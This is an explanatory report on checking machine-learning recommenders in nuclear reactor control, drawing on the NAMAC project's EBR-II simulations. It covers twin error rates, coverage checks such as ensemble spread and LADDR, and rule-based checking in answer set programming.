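# Reasoning-based discrepancy checking for machine learning in nuclear plant control

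## What machine learning does in reactor control and how it goes wrong

Reactor control rooms already contain a good deal of automation, and engineers are now trying to add machine learning. These programs learn from data how a plant behaves, then estimate its condition, forecast what will happen next or recommend an action. They can be wrong without any outward sign. A discrepancy checker is a separate component that compares a learned system's outputs with rules, limits or measurements and raises an alarm when they disagree. Engineers developed the idea mainly around one research system, the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC), which a team led by North Carolina State University designed to recommend control actions to reactor operators.

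### Operators, controllers and the protection system

A reactor core produces heat, and a pumped coolant carries it away. Much of reactor control consists of keeping heat production and removal in balance. Ordinary automatic controllers make the moment-to-moment adjustments. Each compares a measured quantity, such as a pump speed or a water level, with a target and moves a valve, a motor or a control rod to reduce the difference. Engineers can analyse a controller this simple on paper before installation.

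Human operators supervise the controllers and take over when the controllers cannot handle an event. They work from written procedures. Lin's (2022) slides from the NAMAC project, *Development of A Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System for Advanced Reactors*, describe thousands of pages of paper instructions, which a crew follows one procedure at a time and in fixed order, even when several signals arrive at once. The crew has to diagnose the fault, forecast the effect of each possible action, and choose one. NAMAC's designers wanted to hand these tasks to software.

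The reactor protection system is separate from both. Its only purpose is to scram the reactor (shut it down rapidly, usually by inserting the control rods) when a measured quantity such as power, pressure or coolant flow reaches a preset limit. Designers commonly give it four independent channels and require two to agree, so that a single faulty sensor can't cause or prevent a shutdown. Operators can also scram the reactor by hand.

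A learned recommender would advise the operators from outside the protection system. It reads the plant's instruments and proposes an action, such as speeding up a pump. If an operator accepts the proposal, the ordinary controllers carry it out. The protection system still guards against bad advice, but it acts only once a measured quantity has reached its limit, and some of the most important quantities, such as the temperature at the centre of the fuel, have no sensor. A discrepancy checker is useful if it raises the alarm before the protection system acts.

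Nuclear plants are still some way from using a program that recommends pump speeds during an accident. Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) reports that in July 2026 engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first for the United States. The reactor, PUR-1, is a research reactor from 1962 that generates no electricity. According to SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'*, an automated system worked a control device over a cloud connection, and the researchers could refine that system with an AI model of the reactor. Commercial plants are quickly adopting a different kind of AI. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a magazine report that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to take up AI tools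 that year and that most did. The product it describes is a virtual assistant for the nuclear industry.

### Where NAMAC came from

The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy, which funds early-stage energy technology, paid for the work under a programme for safer, autonomous reactors that would cost less to build. Idaho National Laboratory's *INL National University Consortium* puts the award at $3.3 million and the start of work at October 2018. It lists Ohio State and New Mexico State universities, two national laboratories and the companies Zachry Nuclear and TerraPower as partners. Reuters Events' *Researchers develop AI to cut staff costs for advanced reactors* puts the award at $3.4 million and, in its title, gives lower staff costs as the commercial motive.

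The project's final report, *Development of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC) System*, describes a system that gives operators recommendations. The first full paper on the design, *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020), leaves open the possibility that the system could replace conventional control in very small reactors that run remotely. The checker would matter more in those reactors because no operator would be there to notice odd advice.

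### The test case

The team had no running advanced reactor it could use, so it chose a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), an American research reactor cooled by liquid sodium that closed in 1994. Most of the numbers below come from *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021). At full power the reactor produces 60 MW. Two primary pumps, each with a torque of 636.6 newton-metres, drive sodium through the core, which it enters at about 344 °C and leaves at about 443 °C. The hottest point in the fuel is nominally at 605.8 °C, about 79 °C below the operating limit of 685 °C.

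The fault is a loss of flow, meaning a fall in coolant flow through the core. One pump loses torque, so less sodium passes the fuel and the fuel heats up. The fault is realistic, since EBR-II's pumps bound in the 1960s and again in 1970. The remedy is to speed up the healthy pump. EBR-II's emergency procedure told operators to restore normal conditions if they could, and otherwise to scram the reactor and trip the pumps.

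Severe versions of this fault are harder to model than mild ones. Once the failing pump's torque drops below about 150 newton-metres, fuel temperature climbs steeply. Sodium can flow backwards through the weaker pump, the pump can stick, and the core's power shifts in response to the heat. A network trained only on mild faults learns little about how fuel temperature behaves in severe ones.

### From sensor readings to a recommendation

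NAMAC's main components are digital twins. A digital twin is a model, here usually a neural network, that represents part of the plant and takes in data from that part.

The **diagnosis twin** is a neural network that infers the current values of quantities no sensor measures, above all peak fuel temperature. Its inputs are sodium temperatures in the upper plenum above the core and in the high-pressure and low-pressure plenums below it. Lin and colleagues built a feedforward version and a recurrent version. The feedforward network treats each instant separately. The recurrent network carries a hidden state *s* from one time step to the next, so its estimate depends on recent readings as well as current ones. The state is updated as *s*ₜ = *f*(*Ux*ₜ + *Ws*ₜ₋₁), where *x*ₜ holds the current readings and *U* and *W* are weights fixed in training.

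The **strategy inventory** then lists the available actions. Each option combines a final torque for the healthy pump with a time to start the increase. In one demonstration, 245 of 300 options were available. The inventory also projects the future torque of both pumps as straight lines. The researchers supplied the timing and final size of the fault for this projection, but in a real plant the diagnosis twin would have to supply them.

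The **prognosis twin** is a second network that predicts how the plant will respond to each option. It starts from recent history and predicts one step at a time, using each prediction as input for the next, until the end of a 250-second transient. For each option, it outputs a curve of fuel temperature and a curve of core power.

**Strategy assessment.** A scoring rule then ranks the options on fuel temperature, core power and pump torque. Fuel scores 5 points a second between 600 and 615 °C and 1 point between 615 and 685 °C, and loses 10 points above that. Power scores 5 points for staying within 10% of nominal and 1 point within 20%, while torque scores the same for staying within 25% and 50%. The system weights the three quantities equally and sums their scores over the transient.

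**Recommendation.** The option with the highest total goes to the operator, who decides. If no option is acceptable, the recommendation is a scram.

After the operator acts, the discrepancy checker compares the predicted curves with the measured core power and with the fuel temperature from the diagnosis twin. If they differ by more than a set limit, the checker sends a scram signal.

In a run described in the 2020 paper by Lin and colleagues, one pump slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. Ten seconds into the fault, NAMAC recommended immediately raising the other pump to 150% of its nominal speed. When the simulated operator did nothing, peak fuel temperature reached 698.8 °C, well over the limit. When the operator followed the advice, it peaked at 655.5 °C. NAMAC had forecast 664.1 °C, almost nine degrees too high, so the error was in the cautious direction. The training data covered exactly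 this rate of pump slowdown, though, so the run shows that the design works under conditions included in its training.

### What a checker might have to catch

Each step in the sequence can fail, and so can the plant's response to the advice.

| Error | Example in the pump-fault case |
|---|---|
| State outside the training data | The pump loses torque further or faster than in any training transient |
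| Bad sensor | An upper-plenum thermometer drifts, becomes noisy or stops reporting |
| Wrong diagnosis | The sensors are sound but the inferred fuel temperature is too low |
| Wrong forecast | The predicted peak is 650 °C and the fuel reaches 690 °C |
| Forbidden or impossible action | The recommended torque is more than the pump can deliver, or a procedure rules the action out |
| Action ordered but not carried out | The operator accepts the advice and the healthy pump never speeds up |
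| Wrong ranking of sound options | Two options keep the fuel safe, and the one that wears out the pump scores higher |

These errors cause further errors. A bad sensor produces a wrong diagnosis, which distorts the list of options and the starting point of every forecast. Finding the source of an alarm is therefore a separate problem from raising the alarm. The NAMAC studies quantified problems with unfamiliar states, sensors, diagnosis, forecasting and ranking, but not forbidden actions or chosen actions that were never carried out, because the researchers injected each chosen action directly into the simulator.

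### How large the errors were

In 2021, Lin and colleagues trained both networks for the diagnosis twin on 1,024 simulated transients, all with a fault magnitude of 50%, and tested them on other magnitudes. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1% of the reading to one temperature input at a time. The figures are mean squared errors, the average of the squared differences between inferred and true values.

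| Condition | Feedforward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Training transients, 50% fault | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| New transients, 50% fault | 2.62 | 1.94 |
| New transients, 25% fault | 18.96 | 4.93 |
| New transients, 75% fault | 23.33 | 1.41 |
| Training transients, noise on low-pressure plenum | 59.21 | 33.32 |
| Training transients, noise on high-pressure plenum | 44.55 | 5.88 |
| Training transients, noise on upper plenum | 3.10 | 192.76 |

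Taking the square roots of these errors converts them to degrees. At the unseen 75% fault, the feedforward network's typical error grew from 1.6 °C to 4.8 °C, while the recurrent network's stayed near 1.2 °C. But in the last row, noise of 0.1% on a reading of 443 °C, which is less than half a degree, raised the recurrent network's typical error to about 14 °C, some thirty times the size of the noise, and hardly changed the feedforward network's.

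Lin and colleagues' explanation is that a recurrent network responds strongly to the slope of its inputs, and the sodium temperature at the core outlet has the steepest slopes of the three. Random noise adds steep slopes that do not reflect changes in the plant. Lin and colleagues still chose the recurrent network for NAMAC. One reason they gave was that the feedforward network is sensitive to noise on all three inputs, but their own figures do not support this for the upper plenum. They also pointed to further studies in which a recurrent twin with four inputs stayed accurate under sensor drift and noise. The choice may well be right, but it means that whoever builds the checker has to treat a slightly noisy outlet thermometer as a serious fault.

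An outright sensor failure has a different effect. In the 2020 study, Lin and colleagues cut off one input of a feedforward twin five seconds into a transient and replaced it with an average of valid readings. The inferred fuel temperature began to swing wildly ten seconds after the failure when the lost sensor was the one in the high-pressure plenum, and after twenty seconds when it was either of the others. Until then the output looked normal, so a check on the output alone would not have detected the failure.

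The prognosis twin had the largest error. Over 5,000 transients, its mean squared error for fuel temperature was 2,219 with no history and 9.9 with five seconds of history, equivalent to typical misses of about 47 °C and 3 °C. A 47 °C miss is well over half of the reactor's normal margin. Extending the history to twenty seconds gave no further improvement. The error is alarming but one of the easiest to prevent, since a simple rule could block forecasts until five seconds of data have arrived, for instance after a software restart.

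Unfamiliar transients are harder to predict. Lin and colleagues tested the prognosis twin on three databases, one of which supplied its training data. The typical error in fuel temperature was 1.70 °C on that database and 2.62 °C and 4.43 °C on the other two. After they used an automatic search to choose the network's settings, the error fell to 1.18 °C on the familiar database but rose to 3.08 °C and 6.95 °C on the others. A developer who looked only at familiar data would have picked the model that does worse on unfamiliar transients. In the project slides, Lin reports the same pattern for a network that was penalized during training for breaking a heat-conduction formula. The penalty helped on familiar transients, where the error was 1.07 °C, but the error on the least familiar ones was still 5.43 °C.

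The straight-line torque projections added error because real pumps do not slow down in straight lines. The projections were least accurate at low torque, where the fuel is in most danger. Their average error was about 6 newton-metres per pump, well within the team's 5% allowance. But when Lin ran the prognosis twin on projected torque curves instead of the true ones, the twin's typical error rose from 1.74 °C to 2.41 °C.

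The ranking had a different weakness. Its scores jump at fixed boundaries, so a tiny forecast error near one can turn 5 points into 1. When the researchers widened the power bands from 10% and 20% to 15% and 30%, the average error in the power score fell from 1.07 to 0.004, even though the forecasts had not improved. Because the scores are added together, points for power and torque can also offset the penalty for overheating. An option loses 10 points a second while the fuel is above 685 °C, but it can earn 5 on power and 5 on torque, so its total does not change. On the arithmetic alone, an option that briefly exceeds the limit can still rank well if it scores well the rest of the time. A safety limit probably belongs in a separate rule that no score can override.

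All these figures probably overstate the system's performance. The same simulation program, GOTHIC, generated the training data and simulated the plant. The team chose this setup to isolate the networks' errors, and a group that included two of its members had checked GOTHIC against real EBR-II tests. But the figures don't reflect any differences between GOTHIC and a real reactor. The simulation also paused while NAMAC computed its advice, whereas a real plant would keep changing.

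### Which errors matter

A forecast error of 14 °C is harmless when the fuel is steady at 606 °C. In the 2020 run, however, the forecast peak was 664.1 °C, which left a predicted margin of 20.9 °C, and the same error would have used up two thirds of it. An alarm should therefore depend not only on an error's size but on whether it would lead to a crossed safety limit, a harmful action or a failure to shut down when needed. Choosing the second-best of two sound options usually sacrifices some power or pump life, and a checker built for safety can reasonably ignore that.

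The direction of a prediction error also matters. In 2020, Lin and colleagues sorted NAMAC's predictions by whether the predicted and true outcomes were safe. They considered it worst to predict a safe outcome when the true one was unsafe, while the reverse mistake leads to needless caution. With the checker switched off, NAMAC made neither mistake for pump slowdowns at the rate in its training data. It was occasionally too cautious for slower ones, and it made the dangerous mistake at a significant rate for faster ones, which were severe accidents that the networks had not learned. A later test on 46 simulated pump faults found the largest errors in the same kind of accident, where a pump lost all its torque quickly.

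Lin reports much lower error rates within the training range. When errors passed through the whole chain from the diagnosis twin onwards, the system wrongly predicted safety in 0.2% of cases and danger in 1.7%. When the only errors were the prognosis twin's own, it wrongly predicted safety in 0.8% of cases and danger in 0.2%. The extra upstream errors happened to make the forecasts more cautious. These differences are small and come from a single set of simulations, so they are weak evidence, but they give some reason not to assume that a more accurate component always makes the whole system safer.

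A checker can fail to raise an alarm for an error that matters, which is a missed detection, or raise one when nothing that matters is wrong, which is a false alarm. If the checker uses a threshold, tightening it catches more errors but also causes more needless reactor shutdowns. These shutdowns cost money, and after several of them operators have reason to doubt the next alarm.

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats both the learned component and its checker, and NAMAC's design is vulnerable to one. If the upper-plenum thermometer drifts, the diagnosis twin can infer a fuel temperature that is too low. The prognosis twin starts from that temperature, so its forecast is also too low. The checker later compares the forecast with a new fuel temperature that the diagnosis twin infers from the same thermometer. Because both figures are too low, they agree and no alarm sounds. Comparing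 core power as well offers some protection, because power has its own sensor. Power also varies more than fuel temperature. In one of the team's databases, power varied by 12% of its nominal value on average, and fuel temperature by only 2%.

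## Checking whether the plant state lies within the training data

A coverage check tests whether the current plant state resembles the model's training data. It runs before anyone uses the model's output, so it can stop a bad recommendation from reaching the operator. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem out-of-distribution detection, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats it as a safety assurance problem in fields well beyond nuclear power.

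The simplest check compares each reading with its highest and lowest values in training. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2023), in *Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins*, decided against it for NAMAC because physical laws relate the readings to one another. In one of NAMAC's databases, core flow ranged from 50% to 112% of normal and upper-plenum temperature from 99% to 107%. Full flow combined with the hottest sodium would pass both range checks, although full flow ought to keep the sodium cool. They also could not treat severe accidents as unfamiliar and mild ones as familiar, because a severe pump failure starts out much like a mild one, and a network trained on severe failures may handle mild ones well.

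Researchers associated with NAMAC have tried three other measures: the distance between whole databases, the disagreement between several networks, and the amount of training data near a single prediction. All three depend on the premise that a network's errors grow as the plant moves away from its training data.

### Distance between databases

Lin and colleagues compared the training data with three test databases. They turned each database into a smooth probability curve by placing a small bell curve on every data point and adding the bell curves together. They then calculated two distances between the probability curves.

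The Kullback-Leibler (K-L) divergence from a distribution *Q* to a distribution *P* is

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]

It is zero when the distributions match and becomes large when values that are common in *P* are rare in *Q*. Swapping *P* and *Q* changes the answer, so Lin and colleagues added the two directions together to get a symmetric version, *D*(*P*‖*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*P*). The Hellinger distance *H* comes from

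*H*² = ½ Σ (√*P*(*x*) − √*Q*(*x*))²

It is already symmetric. Its value always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to interpret than the K-L divergence, according to *VERaiPHY* (2026), a work on validating AI in physics.

Suppose half the fuel temperatures in training are above 610 °C and half are below, but in operation 90% are above. The K-L divergence is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other, so the symmetric version, which is their sum, is 0.88. The Hellinger distance is 0.32.

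Lin and colleagues set these distances beside the typical error of a recurrent diagnosis twin.

| Data | Symmetric K-L divergence | Hellinger distance | Twin's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 | 0 | 0.02 °C |
| Database 2, from which the training data came | 0.019 | 0.092 | 0.14 °C |
| Database 3, same kinds of transient but different samples | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.35 °C |
| Database 1, where the healthy pump's ramp time also varies | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.34 °C |

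They report a correlation of 0.54 between the K-L divergence and error, and 0.69 between the Hellinger distance and error, and call both strong. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.) Recalculating from the printed values instead gives 0.60 for the K-L divergence and 0.58 for the Hellinger distance, so the apparent advantage of the Hellinger distance disappears.

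Swapping the errors of databases 2 and 3 reproduces both published correlations exactly, which suggests a mix-up somewhere between the calculation and the table. It is hard to tell which version is right. According to the paper's text, database 2 had the smallest error of the three, which matches the printed table. But the text also describes database 2 as nearest to the training data on both measures, and its printed Hellinger distance is larger than database 3's.

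The correlations would be weak evidence in either case. With only four points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.95 to pass the usual significance test. One of the four is the training data itself, which has zero distance by definition and almost always a small error. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.51 and 0.36. No error in the table is larger than 0.35 °C, so the comparison can't show whether distance predicts the errors of ten degrees or more that could hide an overheating core.

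The prognosis twin supports the premise better. Its typical error is lowest for database 2, higher for database 3 and highest for database 1. The K-L divergence increases in the same order, though this comparison has only three points.

A distance between databases also needs many readings, so it can't give an operator a result when it's needed. It suits a review before installation, or a periodic check that the plant's operation hasn't drifted away from the training data. Wang and colleagues describe a version that works on one transient at a time. Gurgen and Dinh used dynamic time warping, which stretches two time series until they line up as well as possible and then measures the remaining gap. They measured the gap between a new transient and the closest one in the training data, and found that a prognosis network's errors rose as this gap grew.

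### Disagreement between networks

Wang and colleagues wanted a score for each prediction. If engineers train several networks on the same data, the networks give nearly the same answer where the data is plentiful, because the data tightly constrains their answers. Where data is sparse, the answers spread out. This spread measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and collecting more data doesn't remove it.

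The score is the standard deviation of the predictions:

σ = √[(1/*M*) Σ μₘ² − μ̄²]

Here *M* is the number of networks, μₘ is the fuel temperature that network *m* predicts, and μ̄ is the average prediction. If five networks predict 639, 640, 640, 640 and 641 °C, σ is 0.6 °C. If they predict 610, 625, 640, 650 and 675 °C, the average is still 640 °C but σ is 22 °C. The check rejects a prediction when σ is above a threshold.

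Wang and colleagues produced the set of predictions in three ways. The most direct was a deep ensemble of ten networks, each trained from different random starting weights. For Monte Carlo dropout, they ran a single network 10,000 times, switching off a random tenth of its neurons each time. For stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), they added noise to the training steps so that the weights kept moving among plausible values, and saved hundreds of sets of weights along the way. Dropout and SGLD approximate a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value.

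To score the check, they also had to decide which predictions it should reject, so they counted a state as covered if the twin's error against the GOTHIC simulation was below a second threshold. In their results, "covered" therefore means "accurate". The results measure how well σ predicts error, which is the useful thing to know, but they don't measure whether a state resembled the training data. In the paper's terms, a false positive is a prediction with a large error that the check accepts, which is equivalent to a missed detection if the error matters. A false negative is an accurate prediction that the check rejects, which is a false alarm.

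The first test used a feedforward twin with twelve plant readings and their rates of change as inputs. The team trained it on 42 transients in which the healthy pump sped up to more than 130% of its normal speed. They then tested it on four similar transients, six in which the pump sped up less, and three in which it didn't speed up at all. They set both thresholds so that 99% of training points fell below each.

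Over all thirteen transients, dropout and SGLD each accepted about 2% of the large errors. But most of the large errors came from the three transients with no pump response, and these were easy to reject. In those transients, SGLD predicted physically impossible temperatures with a very large σ.

In the four familiar transients, the dropout twin made 79 errors above the threshold, and the check accepted all of them. It also accepted 104 of the SGLD twin's 161 errors. Wang and colleagues point out that the dropout errors were all below 5 °C, so they would have done little harm. Still, σ gave almost no help in finding errors in familiar transients.

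In the three unfamiliar transients, the check made the opposite mistake and rejected 98 of the 186 points where the dropout twin's prediction was accurate. Wang and colleagues reasonably defend those rejections because the predicted curve had the wrong shape and some of its points matched the true curve only by chance.

**AUROC.** For the second test, the team compared methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of accurate predictions accepted against the share of large errors accepted as the σ threshold rises. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen large error has a higher σ than a randomly chosen accurate prediction. It is 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for random guessing.

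Suppose two predictions with large errors have σ values of 9 and 4, and three accurate predictions have values of 1, 2 and 5. Pairing each large error with each accurate prediction gives six pairs. The error with σ = 9 ranks above all three accurate predictions, and the error with σ = 4 ranks above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 3 would catch both errors but raise one false alarm, while a threshold of 6 would raise no false alarms but miss one error. The AUROC is the same for both thresholds, so someone still has to choose between them.

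The second test used a recurrent twin, the type that NAMAC adopted, trained on 54 transients and evaluated on 14. In the evaluation transients, the failing pump dropped to about 22% of its normal speed or lower, in combinations absent from the training set. SGLD's AUROC was above 0.9 with the initial error threshold and above 0.96 with the best one. A deep ensemble in which each network also estimated the noise in the data had an AUROC close to 1.0 for any error threshold above 1.5 °C.

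The actual counts depend heavily on the thresholds. In this table "ensemble" means that best-performing version.

| Twin and method | How the team set the thresholds | Large errors accepted | Accurate predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, dropout | Both from training data | 125 of 6,376 (2.0%) | 197 of 4,295 (4.6%) |
| Feedforward, SGLD | Both from training data | 150 of 7,353 (2.0%) | 54 of 3,318 (1.6%) |
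| Recurrent, ensemble | Both from training data | 978 of 8,129 (12.0%) | 459 of 3,449 (13.3%) |
| Recurrent, ensemble | Error limit 1.5 °C, σ from training data | 0 of 5,805 | 1,805 of 5,773 (31.3%) |
| Recurrent, ensemble | Both tuned on evaluation data | 3 of 5,805 (0.05%) | 86 of 5,773 (1.5%) |
| Recurrent, SGLD | Both tuned on evaluation data | 219 of 6,690 (3.3%) | 856 of 4,888 (17.5%) |

The ensemble's result of 3 missed errors in 5,805 may be better than it would be on new transients, because the team chose the thresholds and counted the mistakes on the same 14 transients. Points within a transient are also closely related, so thousands of them carry much less information than thousands of independent tests. The best σ threshold was higher than any σ in the training data, so nobody could have found it from that data alone. Wang and colleagues urge caution about setting the threshold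 that high.

The row with no missed errors and 31% false alarms is probably a fairer guide to how a first installation would perform, since its σ threshold came from training data. An operator might tolerate losing almost a third of the good advice during severe accidents if the alternative was a procedure or a scram.

Tuning the error limit is harder to justify. The limit defines which errors count, so choosing the value that gives the best AUROC changes how the check is tested without improving the check itself. Plant engineers should set the limit based on the safety margin.

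The choice of σ threshold also depends on how much worse an accepted error is than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues minimized a total in which each accepted error counted three times as much as each false alarm. At that ratio, the looser threshold gives a much lower total. By the counts in the table, the stricter threshold would be better only if an accepted error counted as much as more than about 570 false alarms. That ratio would be absurdly high for errors of a degree or two, but it might be too low for an error that hides a damaged core.

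### Training data near the prediction

In *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023) directly measure how close each prediction lies to the training data. Their method, Laplacian distributed decay for reliability (LADDR), which they describe as a "data supervisor", doesn't require looking inside the network, retraining it or running it several times.

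For a new point **x′** and a training point **x**, LADDR calculates a score between 0 and 1:

*L* = exp(−2*D*), where *D* = √[(**x′** − **x**)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (**x′** − **x**)]

*D* is a distance weighted by the matrix *V*, which sets how quickly the score decays along each variable. The score is 1 when the new point coincides with a training point and falls exponentially with distance. Engineers can set *V* by choosing an "extrapolation diameter" for each variable, the width of the region around a training point in which the score stays above 0.2. With a diameter of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.08 and to 0.2 at 0.18. Chen and colleagues rejected any prediction that scored below 0.5, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

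In the test, each point consisted of the upper-plenum temperature, the total core flow and the diagnosis twin's prediction of fuel temperature. Including the prediction makes the check stricter, because the score drops if the readings resemble the training data but the predicted fuel temperature never occurred with such readings in training.

Chen and colleagues used two sets of simulated pump faults. In the familiar set, the failing pump kept at least 51.6% of its speed. A tenth of that data trained the twin and served as LADDR's reference. In the unfamiliar set, the pump slowed to between 38.7% of its speed and a complete stop. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10 °C of the simulated temperature. They deliberately used a poor twin so that LADDR would have many errors to detect.

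| Result | Familiar faults | Unfamiliar faults |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 13,825 | 6,865 |
| Right but rejected | 931 | 3,783 |
| Wrong and rejected | 4,084 | 3,487 |
| Wrong but accepted | 635 | 400 |
| Share of wrong predictions accepted | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Share of right predictions rejected | 6.3% | 35.5% |

Chen and colleagues report the danger as "peril", the share of accepted predictions that were wrong, which was 4.4% for familiar faults and 5.5% for unfamiliar ones. An operator can use peril to judge how far to trust accepted advice, but peril would fall if the twin improved, even if LADDR did not. The share of wrong predictions that LADDR accepted is a better measure of the check itself. LADDR missed between a tenth and a seventh of errors larger than 10 °C, which is respectable for a first attempt with a poor twin but not good enough for a sole safeguard.

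The diameters control the balance between accepting wrong predictions and rejecting correct ones. On the tuning data, with one choice of diameters, the check accepted no wrong predictions but rejected 10.5% of the correct ones. With another, it rejected no correct predictions, but 11.6% of those it accepted were wrong.

The same table tests the premise better than NAMAC's correlations do. The twin was wrong 24% of the time on familiar faults and 27% of the time on unfamiliar ones, so knowing that a fault was more severe than any in training barely helped to predict whether this twin would be wrong. Nearness to individual training points was a much better predictor. Among the unfamiliar faults, 48% of the predictions that LADDR rejected were wrong, against 5.5% of those it accepted. This is presumably partly because even a severe fault passes through ordinary states before it reaches unusual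 ones. However, the twin was made poor on purpose and may not behave like a good one, so the experiment needs repeating with a twin that engineers would install.

LADDR has two further limits. Chen and colleagues had tried it with only three variables, while the twins in Wang's study used twelve readings. As the number of variables grows, training points become sparse and nearly every new point is far from all of them. LADDR also works only for models without memory, so it can't be used with the recurrent twin that NAMAC adopted unless someone extends it to sequences of readings. *Investigating the reliability of machine learning predictions*, a follow-up from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes adjusting the distance calculation for how much each variable varies, and testing it on classifiers as well as models that predict numbers.

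### When a familiar state is misleading

Checking that the present state lies within the training data does not show that later states will. At the start of the transients that Wang and colleagues simulated, the networks' predictions were accurate and close to one another, even in accidents unlike those in training. σ rose only after the failing pump had finished slowing down, and NAMAC may have to make its recommendation before then. The present state could therefore pass the check even though the prognosis twin's forecast includes states outside its training data. Applying the check to every step of the forecast would be a sensible extension. The tests of both σ and LADDR covered only the diagnosis twin.

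Recent work has begun to use measurements from real reactors, which the NAMAC studies lacked. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) tests an autoencoder on data from PUR-1, the Purdue research reactor, as part of the diagnostics for an autonomous control system. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. It makes larger rebuilding errors on unfamiliar data, so the error can serve as an alarm. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) looks for anomalies in measurements from another research reactor, SAFARI-1. Both look for unusual plant data, which is slightly different from detecting data outside a particular twin's training range, since a pump fault can be highly unusual for the plant and still well represented in the twin's training data.

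Faulty sensors are a harder problem, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested one. With slight thermometer noise, the recurrent twin made large errors on transients from its own training set. The noisy readings were so close to the true ones that a check on single readings would probably not have flagged them. A check that also used rates of change would be more likely to detect the noise, because noise makes a steady temperature appear to jump.

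A drifting sensor can also make a state outside the training data appear to lie within it. Suppose a pump fails badly and the sodium leaving the core becomes hotter than in any training transient, but the thermometer reads low. The false reading may match a milder fault from the training data. All ten networks in an ensemble receive that reading, so they can agree closely on a fuel temperature that is too low, and σ stays small. LADDR gives the reading and the prediction a high score because both are close to points in its reference data. This is another common-cause failure, since the same false reading misleads both checks.

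Using more readings reduces this risk, provided they come from independent sensors. If the flow meter still shows a severe loss of flow while the thermometer shows a mild sodium temperature, the training data probably doesn't contain that combination, and the check should reject it. But a coverage check can't distinguish a new plant state from a broken thermometer, and it will miss any false reading that fits the others.

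## Writing plant knowledge as logical rules

A coverage check compares readings with past data and contains no information about how a reactor works. Engineers can state much of that information directly. For example, water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure falls, and a valve may still be open after a command to close it. Once engineers write such knowledge as rules, a computer can test whether the readings and the reported actions are consistent.

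Control-room researchers have worked on this for decades. Bhatnagar, Miller and colleagues (1990) built an advisor that monitored a plant, interpreted its data, followed procedures and diagnosed faults. Fujita, Tohyama and colleagues (1991), developing a system for Japanese reactors, discussed the difficulty of turning models based on deep knowledge into a practical tool, and instead based their diagnosis on a hierarchical "plant abnormality model". OASYS, an operator aid built by Chang, Kang and colleagues (1995), validated signals, monitored the plant, diagnosed alarms and tracked emergency procedures. A similar current tool, Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID, identifies faults from plant data and physics-based models, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*.

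Within the NAMAC project, work on rules began with Hanna, Son and Dinh's *An Artificial Intelligence-Guided Decision Support System for the Nuclear Power Plant Management* (2019). They chose the language answer set programming, and their early tests covered simple cases such as failed pumps and stuck valves. The 2021 reasoning-based checker applied the approach to the output of a machine-learning system.

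### Facts, rules and answer sets

In answer set programming, the programmer states facts and rules, and a separate program, the solver, finds every consistent set of conclusions. The programmer does not tell the solver how to search, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The following program describes a stuck valve:

```
opened(relief_valve).
pressure(low).
stuck_open(V) :- opened(V), pressure(low), not closed(V).
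```

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule, in which `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and the capital `V` stands for any valve. Under this rule, a valve is stuck open if it opened, the pressure is low, and nothing in the program shows that it closed. The word `not` here means negation as failure, so `not closed(V)` holds when the program cannot derive `closed(V)`.

The solver first grounds the program, which means it replaces variables with particular things. This program has only one valve, so grounding produces one useful copy of the rule, with `relief_valve` in place of `V`.

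The next step is to find the answer sets. Vladimir Lifschitz, who helped invent the concept, explains the definition in AI Magazine (2016). We first guess a set of true statements, then delete every rule that contains `not` followed by a statement in the guess, because the guess contradicts that condition. In the remaining rules, we remove the `not` conditions, because the guess satisfies them. Finally, we work out everything that follows from the facts and the simplified rules. If the result is exactly the guess, the guess is an answer set.

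For the valve, three guesses are worth trying. All three include the two facts.

| Guess, besides the two facts | What happens to the rule | What follows, besides the two facts | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It stays, without its `not` condition | The valve is stuck open | No |
| The valve is stuck open | It stays, without its `not` condition | The valve is stuck open | Yes |
| The valve closed | It goes | Nothing | No |

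The only answer set says that the valve is stuck open. Now suppose that a programmer adds two lines:

```
ordered_closed(relief_valve).
closed(V) :- ordered_closed(V).
```

The new rule treats an order to close a valve as proof that it closed. The program can now derive `closed(relief_valve)`, the rule for a stuck valve no longer applies, and the diagnosis disappears. (Extra information can therefore cancel a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction.) A better rule would also require evidence from the plant:

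```
closed(V) :- ordered_closed(V), pressure(steady).
```

With this version the order alone proves nothing, and the solver again concludes that the valve is stuck.

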